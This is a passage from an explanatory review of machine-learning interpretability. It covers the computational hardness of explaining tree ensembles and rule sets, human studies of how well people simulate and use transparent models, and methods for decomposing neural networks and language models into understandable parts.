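One of their remedies is a stricter definition of a sufficient reason. Suppose a score of at least 0 means yes, and the balcony appears in two interaction terms. Without a balcony, the terms contribute −2 and 3, and with one, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so a sufficient reason doesn't need to mention the balcony. The stricter definition adds up the worst case for each term, which gives −4, so the balcony has to stay in the reason. Reasons that meet this definition may be longer than necessary, but they still guarantee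 the decision. In tests on nine benchmarks, they were significantly shorter than those found by removing features one at a time. Refaeli and colleagues can also find the smallest possible reasons efficiently if the interaction terms have few features in common.

### Ensembles and rule sets

In their study of ensembles, Bassan and colleagues prove that the queries in the table are hard for tree ensembles even if every tree is limited to a small fixed size. The difficulty comes from the number of trees. A computer can analyse an ensemble by going through every combination of one end point from each tree, checking whether any input reaches all of them, and noting the ensemble's decision. Three trees with eight end points each give 512 combinations, while a hundred such trees give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

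Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who care about explanations use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. Yang and colleagues do the opposite to make an ensemble readable, limiting trees to three levels. The advice to use a few deep trees also doesn't apply to one-split trees. With yes-or-no features, hundreds of these add up to a weighted vote like the premium model, so sorting finds the smallest reasons.

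Two linear models that vote together are hard to analyse for a different reason. Suppose a flat is accepted only if both models output yes. One does so when the weights of the flat's features add up to at least 1,000, and the other when they add up to at most 1,000. The flat is then accepted only if the total is exactly 1,000. Determining whether any possible flat has that total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

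Some queries are also hard to answer for rule sets, another of the transparent families. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) trace many of these difficulties to the problem of deciding whether a model gives every input the same answer. For a tree, a computer only has to check the end points. For a long set of rules that all lead to a yes, it has to find out whether any input matches none of the rules, which can take an exponential search. They conclude that some explanations are harder to compute for rule sets than for trees, despite the appeal of simple if-then rules.

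### What one explanation rules out

People usually want an explanation of one decision to tell them something about other decisions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines when this is possible. The recipient already knows something about the model, for example that it is a decision tree, which leaves a class of possible models. Learning the decision narrows the class to the models that agree with it, and the explanation may narrow it further. An explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out a set of predictions that was possible before the explanation.

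Suppose a tree rejects a flat of 78 square metres, and the owner learns from a counterfactual explanation that it would have accepted one of 82. If the tree can have any depth, it might still reject a flat of 83, though the owner would probably assume otherwise, because one of its end points may cover only flats between 81.9 and 82.1 square metres. If the owner knows that the tree has at most two levels, it has at most four end points. The rejected flat and the accepted one reach two of them, so at most two remain for predictions that differ from both. Without the explanation, up to three would remain.

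Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several common methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how steeply the prediction changes with each feature) | Any differentiable function | A function whose slope is limited and can't change too fast |
| SHAP values | A tree of any depth, or a GAM whose curves are such trees | A tree of limited depth |
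| Anchor, a rule that holds for most of the inputs it covers | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest one | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |

If a price model is exactly linear, one prediction and its gradient determine the whole model. But if the model may deviate from a straight line by even one cent, this information is lost, because even a tiny wiggle can be arbitrarily steep and the gradient at a single point could have any value. Günther and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of explanations for all the cases in the middle column (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap), so collecting more explanations doesn't help in those cases either.

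The result for GAMs is the most surprising, because SHAP recovers the exact value of each curve at a given point. But if a curve can jump anywhere, its value right next to that point may be completely different. This is a problem only for people who receive the SHAP values without the model, since anyone who can see the whole curve doesn't have to guess its nearby values.

Rules without exceptions and counterfactuals guaranteed to be the closest are informative explanations for trees of any depth. Both describe a whole region in which the decision stays the same. They are closely related to the sufficient reason and the minimum change required, which are hard to compute for neural networks. Most software searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

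Being informative is a low standard, because an explanation meets it by ruling out anything at all, even in a tiny region. "Limited depth" also includes trees with 20 levels and more than a million end points. Günther and colleagues call being informative a necessary but "by no means sufficient" condition for a useful explanation. In another respect the standard is high, because the recipient must rule out a possibility with certainty. A trained tree is unlikely to have a tiny end point exactly where the counterfactual lies, so an explanation that is uninformative in this sense can still be reasonable evidence. Günther and colleagues accept such explanations for debugging and exploring data, but not where people need to rely on them, as in legal disputes. Their results cover only tabular data.

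### Hard classes and easy models

The complexity results describe how worst-case difficulty grows as models get larger, but a trained model has a fixed size. If a neural network has ten yes-or-no features, a computer can answer any query about it by trying all 1,024 possible inputs. A large model can also be easy to analyse if the answer is short. A tree with 60 features has about 36,000 sets of up to three features, and a computer can quickly check whether any of them is a sufficient reason. Ordyniak and colleagues look for such cases systematically by asking how the difficulty changes if the explanation or some part of the model stays small.

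Researchers can already compute exact answers for some models in hard classes. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, did so efficiently for boosted trees and neural networks on a range of benchmarks. Their counterfactuals hold for a region of inputs instead of a single point. For example, if a flat has only a lift, the explanation could be that adding a cellar guarantees a yes as long as the lift stays, whether or not the flat also gets a balcony or a parking space.

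Formal explanations are still hard to compute for large neural networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports them for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but relaxes the definition of an explanation for features that the verification software can't resolve. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses a network's additive structure to reduce the number of calls to such software from exponential to logarithmic. According to the same paper, verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

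A model isn't easy to understand just because a computer can quickly answer a question about it. A computer can almost immediately find the smallest change to an input that would change the output of a decision tree with a million end points, although nobody could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and common beliefs about a subjective one, and don't claim that theirs is the right definition.

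## Do people understand simpler models better?

People can usually work out a smaller model's predictions faster than a larger one's, and often more accurately. But some kinds of complexity hardly slow them down, and a larger model is sometimes easier to use. In the experiments so far, people who could predict a model's output well did not make better decisions with it.

Researchers can test the criteria of transparency on people. A person should be able to work out a simulatable model's output from its inputs in a reasonable time, and to tell what a single part of a decomposable model does. Many researchers also hope that people who understand a model will follow its good predictions and catch its bad ones.

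### A quiz about formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, turned both criteria into multiple-choice questions. They recruited 334 people through university mailing lists, Reddit and Twitter, and asked each eight questions about randomly generated formulas. For simulatability, people chose the graph of a formula or its approximate value. In one question, they chose the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28 (about −41). For decomposability, they judged what happens when one variable moves through a range while the others stay fixed, for example whether the result can become negative.

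Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, and fitted a linear model to the result:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (parts) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another)

A formula's parts are its numbers, variables and operations. Adding "+ 3" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points. Putting the whole formula inside a cosine lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the cosine applies directly to another operation of this kind, such as a square root. Counting the parts leaves out most of this difference.

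The flat-price formula scores 75.3 and 30,000 × √size scores 73.9. The weighted count of operations described earlier ranked them the other way round. The gap is far too small to show which ranking is right, since the fitted model explains only about half of the variation in 73 data points and has an average error of 26 percent. Virgolin and colleagues also pooled the two kinds of question, so we can't tell from their score whether a formula is easy to calculate but hard to take apart. And the variables in the quiz have no meaning, so it doesn't test Lipton's requirement that each input be intelligible.

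### Running a model by hand

Slack and colleagues tested whole models with 1,000 people recruited online. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units, all trained on artificial data with two to five features. People saw the tree as a diagram and worked through the other two models on a worksheet, one multiplication or addition at a time.

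Participants first found the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. They then answered a "what if" question, in which they had to give the model's answer for a slightly changed input without a fresh worksheet. Guessing would have been right half the time on either task.

| Model | Correct simulation | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
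| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The decision tree was clearly the easiest to understand. Logistic regression beat the neural network on the "what if" question, where the network's result was no better than chance, but the difference between them in simulation was not statistically significant.

These percentages overstate how many people could run the models, because some correct answers may have been guesses. If everyone who couldn't run a model guessed, only about 54 percent of people simulated the tree, 27 percent the logistic regression and 20 percent the network. These estimates are rough, because someone who makes an arithmetic mistake can still get the right answer. Even so, most people probably failed to run the logistic regression, though with at most five features it is about as simple as such models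 get.

Logistic regression might have come closer to the tree with a better worksheet. People had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and check whether the result was above 0.5, although the sign of the total already gives the answer.

Slack and colleagues also tested their operation count, the number of steps a program performs to make one prediction. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose only for trees. The logistic regression models and the networks each had a narrow range of counts, and the two ranges did not overlap, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of model type. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but the only models that large in the study were networks.

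### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of decision sets, a kind of model that consists of a list of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand and set them in an invented world, where a computer recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to produce a recommendation, check whether a given one was correct, or decide whether changing an input would change the result of that check.

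Each additional line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each additional concept, meaning a combination of conditions used repeatedly in the rules, added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in more lines had no significant effect. So two rule sets of the same length can take quite different amounts of work, depending on how many concepts the reader has to keep track of.

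Lage and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting a concept: defining it once and using its name in the rules, or writing out its conditions wherever it applied. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer with named concepts. This is some evidence against the idea that splitting a model into named parts makes it easier to follow, although Lage and colleagues suspect that the definitions may have just made the page harder to scan.

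None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues believe this is because they told people to prioritize accuracy over speed, so harder rules slowed people down instead of causing more errors. The selection of participants probably contributed too. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the analysis. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions, so the analysis excluded the people most likely to make mistakes with complicated rules.

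The number of parts is an even worse guide to how well people understand models when the models have different forms. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a decision tree with 31 nodes and a much smaller rule list, both of which approximated a random forest for diabetes risk. The students answered questions about the tree more accurately than questions about the rule list (p = 0.02).

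The rule list was hard because each rule applies only if none of the rules above it does. One question required students to see that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65 percent answered it correctly, compared with 91 percent for the corresponding question about the tree. In a tree, a reader can ignore everything off the path that a patient's case follows. The tree came from the researchers' own method, and they had to adapt the questions to each model, although they had designed the original questions independently of both.

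Interactions between features raise the same issue of form. A GA2M shows them as heat maps, while a conditionally additive local model (CALM) gives a feature separate curves for different situations. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a small study in which 25 people used both to answer questions about how the hour of the day affects predicted bicycle rentals. They got 54 percent right with the curves and 34 percent with the heat maps. When they had to work out how long the prediction takes to drop by 50 rentals, they got 40 percent right with the curves and 12 percent with the heat maps.

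Thirteen participants rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, and they accounted for nearly all of the difference. Each person answered only two questions per model, so the percentages correspond to 17 correct answers out of 26 with curves and 8 with heat maps. The other twelve gave 10 correct answers out of 24 with curves and 9 with heat maps. Everyone saw the curves first, after instructions and five practice questions on them, so the comparison may favour CALM. It still suggests that heat maps are hard to read even for people who use them at work.

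### Do people make better decisions when they can see the workings?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. In its simplest form, the model was

price = 350,000 × (bathrooms) + 1,000 × (square feet) − 260,000

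in dollars. Some people saw this calculation, while others saw only its result. Two more groups had a version with eight features, again with or without the weights. The two versions gave the same rounded price for every flat but one, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best. Judging by the reported test statistics, their average errors were about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than those of the other groups, a large difference. A second experiment, with all prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the United States, gave almost the same result.

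The people who saw all eight weights guessed less accurately than any other group, including those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Anyone with a calculator could do the eight multiplications, so this model would count as simulatable under most definitions. But seeing the weights apparently did not help people who were making quick estimates.

Better understanding of the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary flats, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predicted price. People shown the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box. The difference was about 0.06 standard deviations, and the experiment was large enough that a substantial effect is unlikely.

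This comparison changes both the number of features and the display. The full analyses also compare everyone who saw the workings with everyone who did not. In the first experiment, seeing the workings led people to stray slightly further from the model. In the third, where people revised an earlier estimate of their own, it led them to give the model's advice slightly more weight. Both effects were small, so there is little sign that showing the workings reliably makes people more or less willing to follow a model.

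### Missed errors

The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's workings corrected its error less than people who had the model but could not see them. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the formula values at 1,516,000 dollars, including 1,050,000 for the bathrooms. People without a model gave lower estimates. Among those with a model, the ones who could see its workings stayed closer to the inflated price.

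The effect was modest. In the first experiment, the paper's analysis implies a difference of about $37,000, or 0.2 standard deviations. In the second, the difference was about $6,700 on a price of roughly $150,000, or 0.3 standard deviations. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no significant difference in how far people moved from the model's price.

The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated the price of every flat before they saw the model, which may have made them notice the bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in a visible formula distract people from the flat, and tested this in the fourth experiment. Half of the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those who didn't get the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the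 model's prices for two strange flats less than people who didn't see it, by about 0.35 standard deviations. Among those who got the warning, the difference vanished for one flat and was no longer significant for the other.

This fits the information-overload explanation but doesn't prove it. A visible calculation might also make a wrong price look justified, and a warning to consider the odd layout could counteract that too. The cause matters less in practice because the remedies are easy to apply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until someone wants to see them.

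### Is simulation the right goal?

Slack and colleagues describe their two tasks as a minimum requirement. They argue that a model shouldn't be called interpretable in this local sense if people can't run it or predict the effect of a small change. The defence lawyer in their example has to do both, to check a client's risk score and to argue about what would have changed it.

Simulation is too strict as a general minimum. A bank employee can see from a GAM's curves that the score drops sharply above a certain level of debt, without being able to add up 30 curves by hand. Simulation is also too lenient, because a person can fill in a worksheet correctly without any idea of what the model does. The "what if" question is a better test of understanding, and it was the one the network failed.

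Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, doubt that simulatability is a good proxy for interpretability. They showed 796 people pairs of models for the prices of Airbnb listings and asked which would be more accurate. People saw bar charts of the most important features, with 1 to 19 bars. The number of bars had no detectable effect on their choices.

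Some of the charts showed the actual weights of a ridge regression, which counts as a transparent model. People who saw these charts chose correctly 50.9 percent of the time. The figure was 54.8 percent for people who saw random numbers and 61.6 percent with SHAP, a post-hoc method.

The finding is a reason not to assume that simple models help with every task, but it is weak evidence against simplicity itself. Dinu and colleagues concede that they measured only whether novices can pick the more accurate model from a ranking of features. Which model is more accurate depends on how well each one suits the city where the listings are, and a novice can hardly judge that from a bar chart. The researchers also suspect that people who saw random numbers relied on the prediction errors shown beside the charts.

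The best explanation probably depends on the task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared explanations using simulated users. Explanations that matched the model exactly were best for checking whether it used a forbidden feature. Those that changed little between similar inputs were best for "what if" questions. Sparse explanations, which use few features, were best for predicting the model's output under time pressure, but without time pressure they did no better than exact ones. If real people behave like the simulated users, using few features mainly helps when time is short.

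Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers have begun to use language models as simulated users. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation being tested. If a language model can predict another model's likely answer without the explanation, its success is poor evidence that the explanation would help a person.

### Readers who know the subject

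Most participants in these experiments were lay people paid a few dollars, and most of the models were small. The linear models whose output people had to predict had at most eight features, and the tree for diabetes risk had 31 nodes. None of the studies compared, say, 50 terms with 500, a choice that developers of GAMs and rule sets often face. A tree with 5,000 nodes is obviously harder to read than one with five, but the results don't show where between them a model stops being readable.

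The artificial tasks also removed much of what is supposed to make decomposable models useful. Slack and colleagues named their features a and b, and Lage and colleagues based their tasks on aliens, to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results. But Lipton's criterion depends on prior knowledge, because a part is intelligible only to someone who knows what it stands for.

Bastani and colleagues describe a physician interpreting a decision tree for diabetes risk. The tree rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician knew of no medical reason for this, but suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. The data fitted this explanation, since comparable patients with no previous visit had a higher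 risk than those with one. A hospital that relied on the rating could have withdrawn preventive care from patients who were benefiting from that care.

This is a single case, not an experiment, but it concerns a use of transparency that the quizzes don't measure, which is finding faults in a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used transparency in the same way when they designed their trap. They could tell which flats the model would overprice from the weight on bathrooms in its formula, and they point out that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants saw the same formula, but their task was to price one flat after another, not to look for faults in the model.

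## Can a neural network be broken into parts that people understand?

Researchers have split very small neural networks into parts that people understand, and they can explain some of what small language models do in the same way. Decomposability requires an explanation of every part of a model, and none of their methods yet provides this for a language model.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not consider multi-layer networks decomposable, even though anyone with access to a network can read all of its weights. The obvious parts of a network are its neurons, but a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. Also, only the first layer receives features with known meanings, while later layers receive the outputs of earlier neurons, and nothing in the training gives those outputs a meaning.

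A standard toy network shows the difficulty. It has to pass five features through two hidden units and then reproduce them, and usually only one feature is present at a time. After training, the weights often form a regular polygon. For a pentagon, they are roughly:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
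| Hidden unit 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

If hidden unit 1 has the value 0.31, then feature 2 or feature 5 may be fully present, or feature 1 may be present at 31 percent, so the unit's value alone doesn't identify a feature. The values of both units together do, because only feature 2 produces 0.31 and 0.95. Researchers use the term superposition for this situation, where each column of the table has a clear meaning but neither row does.

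### Splitting the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed a way to find such columns without knowing them in advance. Functional decomposition splits a model's predictions into main effects and interactions, but their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights themselves. It looks for components that meet three demands:

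- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- *Minimality*: for any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- *Simplicity*: each component contains as little machinery as possible. The method approximates this by the rank of its matrices. A matrix of rank one responds to a single pattern in its inputs and produces a single pattern in its outputs.

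In the pentagon network, the component for feature 2 contains the second column of the table and zeros everywhere else. Five such components add up to the whole table, only one matters when a single feature is present, and each has rank one. All three requirements are necessary. Without simplicity, the whole network would qualify as a component, since it adds up to itself and only one component is ever involved. The faithfulness requirement rules out substituting different weights that happen to give the same outputs.

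To find the components, the method estimates how strongly each one affects the output for a given input and runs the network with only the most influential ones. It then adjusts the components to bring the reduced network's output closer to the original, and penalizes them for having high rank or not adding up to the original weights.

Braun and colleagues tested this on three toy networks whose correct components they already knew. In the pentagon network, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but they were about 11 percent too short. The second network had only 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, and the method found a component for each function. Switching off half of the components barely changed the output as long as the relevant ones stayed on. However, some components also contained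 part of a second function. The last network spread its functions over two layers. The method found components that crossed both layers, but more of them mixed two functions than in the second network.

The method needed careful tuning even on these networks, and it takes a lot of memory because every component is as large as the network. For a network with 67 million parameters, 10,000 components would contain 670 billion numbers.

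### From toy networks to a language model

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces memory use by splitting each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, storing a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the newer method also learns to predict which subcomponents matter for an input, whereas the older method kept a fixed number of the most influential components.

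In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced a stricter test of which subcomponents matter. The 2025 version switches supposedly unimportant subcomponents partly or fully off at random. The 2026 version also searches for the combination that does the most damage. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under a lenient test. The stricter test counts them as important because removing either one alone shifts the output by 5.

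The test also rules out using a separate component for every training example, each of which reproduces the network's output for that example alone. Such a set of components would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the network. It fails the test because partly switching on the components for other examples changes the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which they call small. They decomposed all of it except the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 stayed in use, and the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text. When they varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed. This suggests that the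 method doesn't cut the network into finer pieces just because more subcomponents are available.

Many subcomponents have recognizable roles. In one attention layer, which lets the model use earlier parts of the text, one subcomponent responds to the word "it" and another to newlines. The architecture divides such a layer into units called heads, but most subcomponents span several heads, so someone who studied one head at a time would miss these subcomponents.

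Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote a subcomponent that responds to the start of emoticons, and the model then tended to complete them as surprised faces. They had picked a behaviour that looked easy to edit, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

The decomposition loses some of the model's ability. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Parts labelled unimportant can still affect the output. After a 20-step search for a damaging combination of them, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2, so the output barely resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. Robustness matters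 because explanations of single predictions together explain the whole model only if the parts they leave out can be ignored.

Two hundred parts are also a lot to read for one token. Each consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 205 of them contain between 315,000 and 787,000. In practice, a person would have to rely on short labels, many of them written by another language model. The labels also leave out how the parts work together. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how strongly one part influences another but concede that nobody could compute the model's output from the resulting diagram. Lipton's criterion covers the calculations as well as the parameters, so even correct labels for every part would not satisfy it.

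### Training with few connections

Developers can instead train a network to have fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

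Researchers measured complexity by the size of a *circuit*, the part of the network that a particular task needs. Its nodes are single neurons or channels, and its edges are the non-zero weights between them. For each of 20 small tasks in Python code, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node was frozen at its average value. They averaged the number of edges over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss.

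One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works as follows:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there.
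3. The sign of the copied value decides which closing mark the model predicts.

A person could check these steps on paper. Another circuit tracks whether one list is nested inside another. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had looked for is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

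Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand. Each took about a day of a researcher's work, and they had chosen circuits that looked simple. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges, only 9 of which belong to the quotation task. To understand those components fully, someone would have to explain the other 32 as well. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes, though not all, keep the same meaning across ordinary code.

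Making a model sparser without changing its total number of parameters also worsens its predictions. Larger models improve the balance between capability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect them ever to match the leading models.

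### Finding the smallest circuit

A network with only 50 nodes has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of nodes, so trying them all to find the smallest circuit is impractical. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of this search, like the explainability queries about single decisions, are intractable for multi-layer networks. Some remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. The paper also identifies less demanding versions that a computer can solve efficiently.

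These proofs don't prevent anyone from finding a useful circuit, but they affect how to interpret the edge counts. Gao and colleagues found their circuits by training an on-off switch for each node. This method doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit, and they had to remove some unnecessary nodes by hand. Their edge counts are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest circuit. If the search works better on sparse networks than on ordinary ones, part of the 16-fold difference comes from the search rather than the networks.

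### The cost of describing the parts and of interpreting them

In parameter decomposition, complexity is again a criterion, measured as description length. Braun and colleagues start from the principle that the best description of something is the shortest one, and their three demands are meant to give a short description of the machinery a network uses for each input. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short description of the weights is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a part is.

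A short description can also be hard for a person to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the length of an explanation into two quantities. The *representation cost* is the number of bits needed to write down the parts and their connections, and the *interpretation cost* is the number needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has. When the supplier anonymized the inputs of the five-feature logistic regression, for example, the representation cost stayed the same and the interpretation cost went up. Rewriting a model in simpler parts improves the explanation only if it removes at least as many bits from the representation as it adds to the interpretation.

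The worked example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs that recognizes two animals and two colours. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in the model's diagram counts as 16 bits.

| Version of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Representation cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour, but the colour part also receives the animal part's intermediate values | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
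| Fully separate animal and colour parts | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step removes one wire and eight weights, which saves 16 + 64 = 80 bits. The predictions don't change because the colour part made no real use of that connection. Gauderis and colleagues add that the separation does not raise the interpretation cost, though they don't calculate it. Their claim is plausible because a reader can now study colour without thinking about animals.

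The example also shows why the first measure is not enough by itself. The animal part applies two matrices in sequence. Because the classifier is linear, multiplying them gives a single equivalent matrix with 64 weights. The whole model then has 7 boxes and wires and 128 parameters, and describing it takes 112 + 1,024 = 1,136 bits. This version is much shorter and makes the same predictions, but it omits the intermediate step. It is a better description of what the classifier computes, but a worse one of how the original does so.

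Gauderis and colleagues prove that a shorter representation always gives a better explanation if the code assigns shorter descriptions to the models that people find easier to interpret. They acknowledge that their simple code for the example doesn't have this property. Researchers would need to know which models people find easier to interpret before they could design a code that does, and they found no simple answer in the experiments with formulas and rule sets.

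### Language models that are interpretable by design

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design" and write that their language models match equivalent opaque ones "without making any compromise on interpretability". Their theory's three premises are that the model's concepts must mean what the user takes them to mean, its predictions must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in a way the user can follow.

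A *concept bottleneck* meets the second premise directly. The network first estimates how strongly each named concept in a list applies to the text, then predicts the next token from these estimates alone. Because the concepts rarely contain everything useful for the prediction, Barbiero and colleagues add a *residual*, a part of the network that can use any information in the text. They train the concept part on its own error, so the residual can't influence what that part learns, and the residual can be switched off later.

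They tested this on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The concept-only model had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model (lower perplexity means better predictions). Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and their design did best among the interpretable models. When they switched off its residual, perplexity returned to the range of the concept-only model.

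These results do not support the claim. The residual closes most of the gap, but not all of it. It also makes the prediction depend on information that no concept explains, so the complete model violates the second premise.

Anyone can write any black box as a readable model plus a residual. The flat-price formula values a flat of 100 square metres with four rooms at 310,000 euros. If a neural network predicts 355,000 euros, its prediction is the formula's value plus a residual of 45,000 euros, which nobody can explain even though the formula is readable.

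The design does have a practical advantage over an unconstrained residual, which tends to cancel the influence of the concepts. When Barbiero and colleagues changed a concept by hand, the effect on the next token was about twice as large as with an unconstrained residual. Switching a group of concepts fully on instead of off more than doubled the probability of the related tokens. A user can therefore steer the model through its concepts even without being able to explain all of its predictions.

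Even the concept-only model is decomposable only in its last step. That step is linear, so a reader can see how much each concept adds to each token's score, although connecting 623 concepts to 2,000 tokens takes about 1.2 million weights. The concept estimates come from an ordinary transformer, so a reader can learn that the concept "animal" made the word "dog" more likely, but not why the transformer gave "animal" a high estimate.

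Barbiero and colleagues also examined a much larger concept-based model, Steerling-8B by Guide Labs. About 500 of its roughly 33,000 labelled concepts accounted for nearly all of the measured dependence, but the analysis excluded the model's 101,000 unlabelled concepts. Limiting the model to 16 concepts, few enough for a person to inspect, made its predictions worse.

### How many weights can people explain?

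Lipton's criterion applies to every parameter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) came close to testing it directly in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, where they tried to explain single weights. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark".

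To check a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25 percent. The rule could apply to no more than half of all positions, and it had to work reliably on new text. These are the shares of non-zero weights that passed, from a sample of each model's weights outside the attention layers:

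| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code, from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model of general text | 0.4% |

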